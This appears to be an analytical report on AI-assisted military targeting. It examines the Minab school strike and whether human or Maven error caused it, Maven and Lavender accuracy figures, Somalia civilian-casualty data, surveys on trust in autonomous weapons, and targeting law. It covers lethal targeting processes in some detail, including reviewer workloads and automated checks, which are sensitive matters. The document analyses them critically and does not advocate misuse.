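Bloomberg reports that it is unclear whether the team's checks would have raised doubts about Minab. They had a better chance of doing so than most checks, because the team would have started by asking which civilians were nearby, and the school had a website and a label on Google Maps.

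### Was it a human error or an AI error?

The first detailed explanation came in March from Albergotti (2026), whose article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. These sources said the people who study satellite photographs and build target lists had either missed changes at the site and public information about the school, or failed to enter it in the database. Albergotti argued that AI probably would not have made this error, since a closer look at the imagery or a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

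In September, however, officials directly involved in the investigation told Bloomberg that some Centcom personnel had relied too much on the AI in Maven. They had expected it to flag outdated information and inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, though it is unclear why.

Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but added that users of such tools often come to expect things the contract doesn't promise.

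The two accounts contradict each other less than their headlines suggest. The March sources explain how the record came to be wrong, and the later reporting supports them on that point. The wall went up and the analyst's remark was lost years before Maven became central to American targeting. If the September sources are right, nobody caught the mistake partly because people trusted Maven to do a check that it wasn't doing.

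Such a misunderstanding can do real damage. Suppose 5 of every 100 target records are wrong, and staff believe that Maven flags 80 per cent of the wrong ones and none of the correct ones. They will then think that only about 1 per cent of the unflagged records are wrong (1 of the remaining 96). If Maven doesn't check the records at all, the true figure is still 5 per cent. The staff would be five times too optimistic without Maven having told them anything false. (These numbers are invented.)

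This is the kind of automation bias that caused the omission errors in Skitka's flight simulator. It's hard to say how much it contributed to the strike, because "some personnel" could mean three people or fifty, and it isn't known whether any of them worked on the Minab target. Officials who helped run the process may also prefer an explanation that puts some of the blame on a contractor, and Palantir has an obvious interest in avoiding that blame.

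There is also a tension with CNN's account. If the databases already marked the records as stale, the staff didn't need Maven to identify them. Perhaps the marks didn't appear in Maven, or only senior commanders saw them. The unpublished report may resolve this.

According to Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, "human error" should not be separated from AI systems at all, because the systems shape how people process intelligence and make decisions. This view is reasonable for the last few days before the strike, when Maven set much of the pace. It is less convincing for 2019, when an analyst saw the change and the software problem was an ordinary missing link between two databases.

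### Would another check have stopped it?

Another reviewer with the same record would probably also have approved the school as a target, because the outdated entry seems to have been a typical common-cause error. There is a small chance that an unusually careful reviewer would have noticed the playground in the old pictures and questioned the site's listing as a naval facility.

A reviewer with fresh imagery would have had a much better chance. A picture from December 2025 appeared to show people playing in the schoolyard, according to *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), a Chinese report on CNN's findings. Such a review would also have been feasible. At ten minutes per target, checking recent pictures of 1,000 sites takes about 167 hours, or a week for two analysts working twelve-hour days. This is far less than the year that staff needed for North Korea, because the analysts would only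 look for signs of civilians and would not check the rest of the record.

But the analyst in 2019 also saw the change, and the later reviewers may have had recent imagery too. Recent imagery would have saved the school only if the person looking at it could take the target off the list or reach somebody who would.

The third possibility is an automated check for inconsistencies. Some targeting experts suggest comparing each target with public sites such as Google Maps and sending any conflict to a person. The school was labeled there, so such a check would probably have caught this error. An even simpler program could have searched the other intelligence tools for remarks about the same coordinates and found the one from 2019. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the underlying intelligence for reasons to disqualify a target. A person familiar with the work says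 it has already caught some anomalies. This suggests that the check was feasible, though it doesn't show that the earlier version was faulty.

A check for inconsistencies should also produce fewer alerts than a check for age, which makes people in a hurry more likely to read them. Suppose 500 of 1,000 records are old, and 10 of the 1,000 sites contain a school or hospital. An age check raises 500 alerts, which take staff about 167 hours at 20 minutes each. If a map comparison finds 8 of the 10 sites and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others, it raises about 28 alerts, which take a little over nine hours.

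The map comparison misses any school that isn't on the map. An enemy who knew about the comparison could also label barracks as schools, so a person would still have to judge each alert. Staff would need to know what the program checks, or they would again assume too much when no alert appears. Alerts also achieve little if commanders can override them. The age warnings were already an automated check, and if CNN's sources are right, commanders bypassed them.

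## What casualty and performance records show

It is hard to tell from public records whether decision chains with fewer people and more software make fewer mistakes. Armies release a few figures from tests and exercises, and outside groups count civilian deaths from local reports, but the two rarely cover the same strikes. That makes it difficult to connect a change in software with a change in deaths.

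### Twenty people instead of two thousand

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) examines how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System. It reports that a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff.

"Performance" here seems to mean speed and output. Probasco writes that the Iraq cell is widely seen as the most efficient in American military history, and General Michael Kurilla, who championed Maven, judged the project by the efficiency of targeting. Probasco's comparison doesn't count wrong approvals by either cell. Kahn and colleagues repeat the comparison and add that Maven cut the time needed to target accurately by a factor of 100, but they don't give an error rate either.

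The conditions were also very different. The 18th Airborne developed its methods in exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which start with simple simulations and end with units firing live rounds at practice targets. The Iraq cell worked in a war, against an enemy who was trying to hide.

The two headcounts may not cover the same jobs. The 2,000 included people who supported their cell, while the 20 all worked in the cell itself. Maven also relies on people outside the cell, including staff from at least 21 software and AI companies, so some of the work probably moved elsewhere instead of disappearing.

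Army leaders hope that firing units using Maven will eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour, choosing some targets and dismissing others. If a cell of 20 people did that, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. With 2,000 people, it would get two hours. A lawyer can't do much in 72 seconds, so the quality of the decisions would depend heavily on earlier work.

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* argues that Maven can speed up targeting without loss of rigour or judgement. It points out that people can check the labels the AI puts on images. Such checks could help the system work well, but experiments on automation bias give some reason to doubt that hurried people would make them.

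### How often Maven recognises an object

The name Maven refers to both a project and a platform. Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, trained computer-vision models to recognise vehicles, people and other objects in pictures. The Maven Smart System combines those models' results with other data. The published accuracy figures measure object recognition, which is only one step in choosing a target.

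The best-known figures appear in Military Times, citing Pentagon data in a 2024 Bloomberg report. Maven identified about 60 per cent of objects correctly, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its rate fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. The journalist Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven* contains other figures. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the book, describes models that did much worse after moving from Afghanistan's dusty ground to the green jungle of the Philippines.

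| System | Conditions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Human analysts, data published in 2024 | Overall | 84% |
| Maven, data published in 2024 | Overall | About 60% |
| Maven, data published in 2024 | Bad weather or poor visibility | Under 30% |
| Models described in Manson's book | Afghanistan | 70% |
| The same models | Philippines | 30% |
| First Maven models | New terrain, uncertain conditions | Under 30%, at times under 10% |
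| Experimental Air Force system, 2021 | Real conditions | About 25% |

The Air Force system reported 90 per cent confidence, but three out of four of its answers were wrong. A general said the errors came from training the system on the wrong data. An officer who saw only the confidence score would have had no warning of the errors.

Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting fails to capture more than half of targets because they are camouflaged. His company leaves the final strike decision to an operator.

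"60 per cent correct" is also incomplete. If it means that Maven found 60 of every 100 launchers, it leaves out how many lorries Maven misidentified as launchers. When launchers are rare, those false alerts can far outnumber the true ones.

A program that is less accurate than human analysts can still be useful because it can examine more images. Suppose 100 launchers are spread evenly through a collection of images, and analysts have time to view a tenth of it. They see about 10 launchers and recognise 8. A program that searches the whole collection and recognises only 60% of the launchers finds 60. An army that uses the program will find more real targets, but it may also attack more wrong ones unless somebody checks the alerts carefully.

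The 2024 figures are old for this technology, and the Pentagon doesn't seem to have published newer ones. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* reports a more recent test, but of general-purpose AI models rather than Maven. In late 2026 the evaluation company Vals asked the models to identify military targets in satellite photographs of Minab from 2024 and 2025, which showed the wall between the school and the base next door. Claude Opus 5.5 performed worst, marking the school in 69 per cent of trials. Anthropic called the results unacceptable.

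This test result counts against the suggestion, made soon after the Minab strike, that AI looking at recent pictures would probably have avoided the mistake. But the test used a simplified version of one difficult site, right beside a real base, and the researchers sometimes limited the models to three targets. The test would be more informative if human analysts had also taken it.

### Somalia before and after Maven

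Civilian deaths measure what matters more directly than recognition scores do. According to Manson, the American military introduced Maven's models to Somalia at Baledogle Airbase in December 2017. In November 2026, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) compared civilian deaths in Somalia in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. Shabibi wrote it for Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, and The Intercept published it as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*.

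Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures. The last row of the table is calculated from them.

| Measure | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

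If each strike in the second period had killed as many civilians, on average, as one in the first, the total would have been about 60. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher average toll per strike accounts for the other 19.

The higher toll per strike is weak evidence that targeting got worse. About 9 of 64 strikes (1 in 7) harmed civilians, compared with about 31 of 153 (1 in 5). If the risk of harming civilians had stayed the same, chance would still produce a gap that large roughly a quarter of the time.

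Maven could have contributed to the number of strikes, since one of its purposes was to find more targets faster, but the rules had also changed. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Brian Castner of Amnesty International said on Democracy Now! that commanders had needed near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians, and now needed only reasonable certainty. Donald Bolduc, who commanded American special operations forces in Africa at the time, told The Intercept (2020) that the burden of proof for choosing targets "changed dramatically".

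Officers lower in the chain of command could also approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more. Strikes in Somalia came to involve more automation and fewer levels of approval at about the same time, so even if targeting did get worse, these totals can't show which change was responsible.

The new rules came about nine months before Maven, so they already applied during the last part of Shabibi's first period. Researchers could partly test whether the rules or Maven had more effect by splitting that period at March 2017. If the toll per strike jumped then and stayed level after December, the rules would be the more likely cause. But with only 64 strikes to divide, the result would be very uncertain.

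Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. His data support that conclusion but are too weak to show that Maven increased harm. He concedes that other factors contributed, and says it is nearly impossible to determine AI's role from a large enough sample because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

### Disputed counts

Even the number of strikes is uncertain. AFRICOM, the American military command for Africa, officially counted 47 strikes in Somalia in 2018, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019). *At Least 12 Somali Civilians* gives 63 for 2019. The two figures total 110, while Airwars' data includes 153 alleged strikes for almost the same two years.

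Dividing the 79 deaths by 110 strikes would raise the deaths per strike from 0.52 to 0.72, but the higher figure is probably misleading because some of the deaths may come from strikes that AFRICOM never declared.

The death counts have similar problems. *US Forces in Somalia*, an older Airwars page, estimates that declared or likely American actions killed between 91 and 167 civilians in the whole campaign since 2007. Yet the minimum deaths in Shabibi's four years add up to 104, more than the older page's minimum for the whole campaign. Airwars may have used different rules for which strikes to include, or revised its records.

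AFRICOM accepts far fewer cases. The Intercept (2019) obtained a document showing that the command tracked 14 allegations of civilian casualties in Somalia in 2018 and judged two of them credible. The document and a former commander's remarks suggested that AFRICOM might be counting all men of military age as combatants. If so, AFRICOM would record a strike on the wrong man as a success.

AFRICOM has reasons to be cautious about allegations. In 2019 it said that the armed group al-Shabaab used old or doctored footage and forced local people to make false claims. AFRICOM also requires a preponderance of evidence, meaning that American responsibility must be more likely than not. UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link Jamaame civilian deaths to US strikes* describes how the command applied this standard to reports that 10 to 12 civilians had died near Jamaame in November 2025. AFRICOM confirmed carrying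 out strikes in the area but did not find enough evidence to connect them with the deaths. A UN-led network recorded 12 civilian deaths there but couldn't tell which forces had caused each one.

During the second period, AFRICOM stopped announcing how many people its strikes killed, according to Garowe Online's *US stops sharing details of deaths and damage in Somalia airstrikes* (2019), so outsiders also lost a way to check casualty counts.

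According to Bot Mutiny, the Intercept article includes no reply from the Pentagon. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war, but its quoted reply included no figures.

### The vehicle near Barisha

People outside the military can rarely connect Maven with a particular attack. One case where they can is the 2019 American raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Shabibi, drawing on Manson's book, reports that Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack. A man named Barakat later said that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm.

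If Barakat's account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and people then mistook it for a threat. Maven still contributed to the wrong approval, because without the detection there might have been no attack. A program that misses fewer objects gives the people who review its detections more chances to approve a wrong target, so better recognition alone doesn't guarantee fewer civilian deaths.

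### Lavender's 10 per cent

Lavender, the Israeli system mentioned earlier, is one of the few systems with a reported error rate for identifying targets. In April 2024, +972 Magazine published accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers, who said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. According to these sources, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that about 90 per cent were correctly identified, and the army then allowed wide use of the lists. The source who described spending about 20 seconds on each target said he mostly used the time to confirm that the target was a man.

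The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

If the sources are right, the system wrongly marked 3,700 people as militants, 10 per cent of the 37,000 it marked. This error rate is more useful to a reviewer than Maven's 60 per cent because it gives the share of proposed targets that are wrong. But it depends on what the checkers counted as a militant, and a loose definition would make the system look more accurate than it was. It also doesn't show how many of the 3,700 the army attacked.

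A reviewer who spends 20 seconds checking only whether the target is a man can catch very few of these errors. But if the army's account is right, analysts may have removed many of them. The two accounts imply very different final error rates for the same software.

Neither account compares Lavender with analysts working without it. Lavender made the list more accurate if those analysts would have been wrong about 15 per cent of similar people, and less accurate if they would have been wrong about 5 per cent. Even if Lavender made the list more accurate, it could have done harm by making it much longer.

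### Mistaken identity and harm to bystanders

A count of civilian deaths combines wrong approvals with other kinds of harm. Some civilians die because an army mistakes them or their home for a target, and others die because they are near a correctly identified target. A better detector could help with misidentification, but it wouldn't save a militant's family if the commander knew they were at home and attacked anyway.

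To judge what AI has changed, researchers would need to know how often misidentification caused civilian deaths before these tools spread. American records are a poor basis for that estimate. Margulies's *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* cites a 2022 RAND finding that the US military lacked the structures to analyse and monitor trends in civilian harm. Individual investigations had found mistaken identity, as in Kabul, but researchers can't work out from them what share of all civilian deaths misidentification caused.

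Margulies also cites a 2022 report in which Larry Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski of CNA, an American research organisation, proposed using AI to give planners more information about civilians' daily routines. This could reduce both kinds of harm. A planner who knows when children arrive at a building may realise it is a school, or may wait until night to attack a depot next door.

But night strikes caused the largest share of casualties in a review of 884 American and coalition air operations between 2007 and May 2025. The review, summarised in Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia*, was backed by a network of Arab investigative journalists. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official responsible for civilian protection, explained that targets are easier to find at home at night, when their relatives are there too.

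The same review linked the civilian toll to the rules for authorising strikes and the amount of civilian harm that commanders may accept. Looser rules can raise the casualty count even when every target is identified correctly, which is another reason not to treat the count as a measure of how well people or software identify targets.

### Why the effect of staff numbers is still unknown

A fair comparison would need strikes from similar operations, some with more reviewers and some with fewer. For each group, researchers would need to know how many targets the staff considered, how many they rejected, and how many of the targets attacked were wrong. None of the records discussed here has all three numbers. The number of strikes in Iraq and Syria that used Maven is classified.

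Even if the Pentagon released every file from the war with Iran, it would be hard to tell how Maven affected the results of American strikes. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 strikes. That leaves few strikes without Maven for comparison, and those few might be unusual in other ways. Comparing Iran with an earlier war wouldn't solve this, because the enemy, the weapons and the rules were different, and the Pentagon had also cut its civilian-harm staff.

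Software can also increase the number of strikes so much that a lower error rate doesn't mean fewer deaths. Suppose a headquarters attacks 100 targets a day and 4 per cent are wrong. If new software lets it attack 1,000 a day and 2 per cent are wrong, it makes 20 wrong strikes a day instead of 4. An officer could truthfully report that the error rate had halved even though a casualty monitor had correctly counted five times as many wrong strikes.

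A faster headquarters may also run out of well-documented targets. If it attacks those first, the next 900 will tend to have older or thinner records, and the error rate could rise even though the people and the software are as good as before.

Exercises are a more promising source of evidence than wartime records because they could include the test with planted errors. When Probasco studied it, the 18th Airborne developed Maven in 90-day cycles timed to match regular exercises. The corps could vary staff size and software separately, for instance by having cells of 20 and 40 people work with and without Maven. If reviewers' mistakes were independent, about 200 planted wrong targets per arrangement would usually be enough to detect a rise in the catch rate from 80 to 90 per cent. Shared mistakes would increase the number needed. Staff in an exercise may also be more careful or less tired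 than staff in a war.

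## Surveys on acceptance and blame

Exercises could show an army how often its staff and software make mistakes, but not how the public would react to those mistakes. Legitimacy is acceptance by the public, allies, courts or legislatures that an action was rightfully decided, and a strike can lack it even when it hits the right target. Researchers usually study such reactions by describing a hypothetical use of AI and asking people whether they trust or support it. Trust and support can differ, since someone may expect a drone to make mistakes and still want the army to have it. Neither answer shows whom that person would blame if a missile hit a school.

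### Officers and cadets

In October 2023, nearly 100 officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which teach many of America's future generals and admirals, each rated their trust in nine imaginary AI technologies used in a large war against a comparably strong enemy (Lushenko 2026, *AI, trust, and the war room*). In this conjoint experiment, Lushenko randomly varied nine features of the scenario at once, including the technology's purpose, accuracy and autonomy and the number of civilians it killed, so that he could estimate the effect of each separately. He converted the ratings from a 1–5 scale to a 0–1 scale.

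| Feature | Lower trust | Higher trust |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Strikes: about 0.61 | Intelligence collection: 0.68 |
| Control | Fully autonomous: 0.59 | Shared by person and machine: 0.68 |
| Accuracy | Moderate: 0.59 | Maximum: 0.70 |
| Regulation | None: about 0.58 | International: 0.67 |
| Civilian deaths | Most: 0.47 | Fewest: about 0.78 |

The values marked "about" combine his published averages with his estimates of each feature's effect.

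The officers trusted shared control more than full autonomy by 0.09, or roughly a third of a point on the original five-point scale. Combining full autonomy with strikes lowered their trust by 0.12. They also trusted shared control more than purely manual operation, so their trust did not simply rise with the amount of human control.

Civilian deaths had more than three times the effect of autonomy and more than four times the effect of purpose. This suggests that officers distrust strike technology largely because it might kill civilians, and much less because it carries out strikes. However, the scenarios ranged from at most two civilian deaths to 200 or more, and a narrower range would probably have produced a smaller effect.

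The officers in Lushenko's survey read about a new technology that Army forces used on the ground, in the air or in space. Lushenko presents the results as evidence about AI in strategic decisions, such as whether to escalate a crisis. His earlier article about the same survey, the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, describes it as a study of working with machines on the battlefield, which fits the scenarios better. He argues that officers probably weigh similar things at every level of war, which is plausible, but the survey didn't test it.

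He also defines trust as expecting a technology to perform reliably, and distinguishes this from judging its use to be legitimate. An officer could give a drone the highest trust rating and still think that nobody had the right to order the strike.

In November 2023 Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps. They trusted the technologies more than the officers did and were more willing to accept inaccurate ones, especially if they contributed a lot to the mission. The article gives no figure for the difference. The result is compatible with the West Point cadets' resistance to wrong advice, because this survey compares cadets with senior officers rather than civilians. *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024), by Lushenko and Sparrow, examines what shapes cadets' trust. Lushenko cites their joint research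 as further evidence that people in the armed forces don't want to leave decisions entirely to machines.

### Watching, advising and killing

The American public seems to care about human control too, though less than the officers do. In *Exploring the artificial intelligence “Trust paradox”*, Kreps, George and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,008 Americans in October 2022 about AI in driverless cars, armed drones, surgery, police surveillance and social media moderation. They randomly varied the AI's autonomy, its accuracy and who regulated it.

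On a five-point scale, full autonomy lowered the public's support by 0.13 points and trust by 0.12, compared with human control alone. Shared control did not significantly change either. Converted to the officers' scale from 0 to 1, the public's support fell by about 0.04 from shared control to full autonomy, less than half the officers' fall in trust. The officers may value human control more, but they also rated only military technology, while the public's average includes cars and surgery.

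Accuracy affected support about three times as much as autonomy did. Support rose by 0.39 points when the AI was correct 99 per cent of the time instead of 85 per cent. The public may give too much weight to such accuracy figures, since the launcher detector was also 99 per cent accurate and most of its alerts were wrong.

Police surveillance was the only use that people supported significantly more than driverless cars, by 0.16 points. Armed drones scored 0.05 points above cars, which could easily be due to chance. Surveillance therefore scored about 0.10 points above drones, which by a rough calculation is just short of the usual threshold for significance. This gap is also weak evidence about military ISR, because people may support police cameras in the hope of being protected from crime.

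Support was higher than trust for all five uses, by about 5 per cent of the scale. In a second experiment, people supported drones more when AI replaced human judgement than when AI assisted it. This fits poorly with the first result on autonomy. Kreps and colleagues suggest that people may not know how drones work, or may be more open to autonomous drones than scholars think.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), a more recent survey, distinguishes better between military uses of AI. It asked 9,000 people in nine countries how appropriate they found six uses of AI, on a scale from 1 to 7. The polling company Ipsos conducted it in January 2026, shortly before the war with Iran.

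| The researchers' category | Non-lethal use | Lethal use |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | Identifying potential targets for air strikes |
| Human in the loop | Recommending safe evacuation routes | Suggesting attack options during combat |
| Autonomous | Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | Detecting and destroying enemy units "without human intervention" |

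In every country, people on average rated the non-lethal uses higher than the lethal ones. The gap was larger in Europe than in China and Taiwan. Among the lethal uses, identifying targets scored highest and the autonomous weapon lowest, but the weapon's average fell below the middle of the scale only in Britain, at 3.89. The description called the weapon a defence system, which may have raised its ratings.

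Support also fell more with full autonomy for lethal uses than for non-lethal ones. Jungherr and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people care about human control mainly when AI can kill. But the survey's wording could also explain the difference. Only the autonomous weapon is described as acting without human intervention, while the description of drones that disrupt communications doesn't specify whether a human intervenes. None of the six descriptions mentions a person who approves the action, so the survey can't show how much an approver adds to public support, even for the uses it classifies as having a human in the loop.

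The best predictor of support was a person's general opinion of AI. Each extra point of belief in AI's benefits to society went with 0.45 points more support for the six uses together, compared with 0.17 for each extra point of hawkishness. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions hardly predicted overall support, but it predicted opposition to the autonomous weapon. These are correlations, so they don't show that persuading people of AI's benefits would make them accept its military use.

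People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive, which the researchers hadn't expected. One of their explanations is that people who consider AI dangerous may not want their own army to lack it when enemy armies have it.

### When the machine makes fewer mistakes

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka tested whether people would accept an autonomous weapon that made fewer mistakes than a human-controlled one. For *Algorithmic Aversion?* they surveyed 999 Americans in June 2022 about an imaginary UN-backed operation against Boko Haram, an armed group in Nigeria. In the scenario, a commander wants to attack a suspected training camp in a village. Participants chose between a remotely piloted drone and one that selects its own target. The researchers randomly varied what participants read about each drone's risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents.

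| Information about the risk | Share choosing the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Both drones equally risky | About 13% |
| Remote-controlled drone somewhat riskier | About 61% |
| Remote-controlled drone much riskier | About 66% |

The last three shares are rough calculations from the published odds ratios. The biggest jump, between the second and third rows, corresponds to an odds ratio of 10.24. The difference between the last two rows could easily be due to chance. People seem to have cared much more about which drone was safer than about how much safer it was.

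Part of the initial opposition came from a belief that autonomous drones make more mistakes. In a separate survey, 300 Americans read the version without risk figures and estimated the chance of misidentification at about 55 per cent for the autonomous drone and 37 per cent for the other.

But most people preferred the human-controlled drone when the risks were equal. Bigman and Gray found a similar aversion to machines across medical, legal, driving and military decisions in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, and linked it partly to the perception that machines lack a complete mind. The drone experiment can't show how strong this preference is, because participants had to choose one drone or the other. When the risks were equal, even someone with a very slight preference for a human pilot would choose the human-controlled drone.

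The reasons people give for opposing autonomous weapons suggest that their views are less flexible than the experiment indicates. In a 2020 Ipsos survey, about 66 per cent of opponents said that leaving lethal decisions to machines would cross a moral line. Some may object regardless of safety, since about a third of the participants in the experiment still rejected the autonomous drone when it was much safer. The researchers found only limited evidence that concern for human dignity explained such opposition.

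The effect of risk information doesn't seem to be limited to Americans. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues report in *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* that the information had similar effects in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Their summary doesn't give the size of the effects.

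In the American experiment, participants read that the risk figures came from earlier operations. Governments rarely publish comparable figures, so the public would probably have to rely on the army's claim that the autonomous drone was safer. If the drone proved less accurate than promised, people who had supported it for its accuracy would have good reason to change their minds.

### Whom people blame

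A common objection to autonomous weapons is that nobody could be held responsible for their mistakes. *Algorithmic Aversion?* tested whether naming someone responsible would make people more willing to choose an autonomous drone. One group read only that the two drones they could choose between were equally risky. Another group also read that officers in the chain of command had to minimise the danger and would answer for any unlawful killing of civilians. This second group was not significantly more likely to choose the autonomous drone.

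The two groups had 391 people in total, so the experiment could easily have missed a rise of five percentage points. Participants may also have assumed from the start that somebody would be accountable.

In another survey for the same article, 57 per cent of 1,037 Americans thought it would be harder to assign legal accountability for civilian deaths if the drone was autonomous, and 55 per cent thought the same about moral responsibility. Yet people who thought so were no less likely to choose the autonomous drone, and participants in the main experiment rarely mentioned responsibility when explaining their choice.

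Blame may still matter after a real strike. The participants were choosing a weapon before anyone had died, and people who are indifferent to accountability at that point may demand it when they see pictures of dead children. The survey also asked how difficult it would be to hold someone accountable, not whether the commander, the crew or the software's designers deserve the blame.

Other research suggests that people may react more harshly to machine error. *Algorithmic Aversion?* cites psychological evidence that people tolerate human mistakes much better than machine mistakes, and Lushenko cites research suggesting that people tend to blame the machine when a human-machine team makes a mistake. Each mistake by an autonomous weapon could therefore do more political damage than a human mistake, even if the weapon made fewer of them. But blaming the machine could also protect a commander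 who would otherwise be held responsible.

Lushenko suggests that approval by Congress may also help shield commanders when something goes wrong. In his survey, officers who favoured requiring Congress to approve the use of AI trusted it more, by 0.14, although this result was not significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The survey measured trust in the technology, so it can't show whether the public would blame commanders less.

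None of these surveys took place after the Minab strike, whose cause is disputed. People may become more afraid of machine error if they conclude that software chose a school as a target, but they might become more willing to accept software that checks officers' work if they conclude that officers ignored warnings about old records.

### One approver or three

None of the studies reported here varied the number of people who had to approve a strike. Lushenko and Kreps compared degrees of machine control, which shows whether people want a human involved but not whether they prefer three approvers to one. Adding approvers could reduce the blame on each of them because they share the decision. It could also increase the blame because several people missed something that any one of them should have noticed.

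None of these studies directly compared an ISR error with a strike error. Lushenko's experiment came closest, because it randomly combined purposes such as intelligence collection with different numbers of civilian deaths. He could have tested whether the same number of deaths reduced trust more when the technology's purpose was strikes, but his article doesn't report that comparison. He admits that some of the combinations were unrealistic, such as a communications relay that caused civilian deaths.

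A more realistic experiment could begin with an analyst who mistakes a school for a barracks. In one version, the mistake stays in a report. In another, a commander attacks the school while it is empty, and in a third, the attack kills children. Comparing the first two would show how much people object to the attack itself, and comparing the last two would show how much the deaths add. The researchers could also vary whether one officer or three approved the strike, and whether a person or a program made the original mistake. Participants would say who was to blame and whether that person should resign. The researchers would need about 390 people in each group they compare to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 50 to 40 per cent in the share who want the commander to resign.

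Surveys like these are less suited to studying escalation, such as how a government responds when an enemy shoots down one of its aircraft. The response may depend on whether a crew was aboard, since the loss of a surveillance drone kills no one. None of the experiments reported here tested this. Lushenko mentions Erik Lin-Greenberg's research on drones and crisis escalation, but only as a reason to study whether the type of conflict and the target also affect trust in AI. A wargame, in which players act as a government's leaders, would test escalation better than a question about trust because it records what the players decide to do. Some groups could lose a drone and others a crewed aircraft on the same surveillance mission, and researchers could compare how many groups retaliated in each case.

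## Political consequences of surveillance errors and strike errors

No experiment has compared the political damage from intelligence errors with that from strike errors, so the best evidence is historical. Strike errors usually differ from intelligence errors in ways that should make them more politically damaging.

| Question | Surveillance error | Strike error |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone undo it? | Often, if someone corrects every copy of the record | An army can apologise and pay, but cannot undo the deaths |
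| Who finds out? | Often only people with security clearances | Neighbours, journalists and anyone who buys satellite pictures |
| Who are the victims? | Hard to name, and they may never know | People with names and families |
| What does the law require? | Respect for privacy, plus the agencies' own standards | Everything feasible to verify the target |
| Who must answer? | Agency heads, often behind closed doors | Commanders, and often the whole government |

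Much of this table does not apply to the famous surveillance errors, because the public seldom hears of a surveillance error until it has done a lot of damage.

### The duty to verify a target

Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that they are not attacking civilians or civilian objects. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military. Article 52 requires them to presume, in case of doubt, that a school or a house is not in military use. The United States has never ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

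"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. A staff planning to attack the compound can order new pictures and wait, so they must do more to meet the duty than a crew with twenty minutes to deal with the truck.

An honest mistake isn't automatically a breach of the law, because the legal standard is based on the information reasonably available to the commander. But relying on old data can be a breach. Human Rights Watch treats the reported use of outdated intelligence at Minab as a failure to take all feasible precautions. Joseph Orenstein, in a legal analysis quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab Revisited* (2026), argues that approving a strike on a fixed site without current, verified intelligence is a violation in itself if the enemy can't stop the attacker from observing the site.

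The protocol also requires defenders to keep civilians away from military objectives as far as they can. Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, suggests questions for the Pentagon's investigators, and the introduction to his post raises the question of why Iran would put a school next to a military facility. Even if a defender ignores this duty, the attacker must still verify the target.

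Article 57's duty to verify applies to attacks, which the protocol defines as acts of violence, so surveillance has no exact equivalent. An analyst who reports that a closed barracks is still open may break an agency's rules on sources and uncertainty, but doesn't break Article 57. Privacy laws mostly limit whom a government may watch and how, and do much less to regulate the accuracy of its conclusions. The duty to verify can require more surveillance, because staff have to observe a building to check it.

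### The embassy in Belgrade

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with five satellite-guided bombs. The strike killed three Chinese journalists and injured about twenty people. The CIA had proposed the target after mistaking the embassy for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, which was a few hundred metres away.

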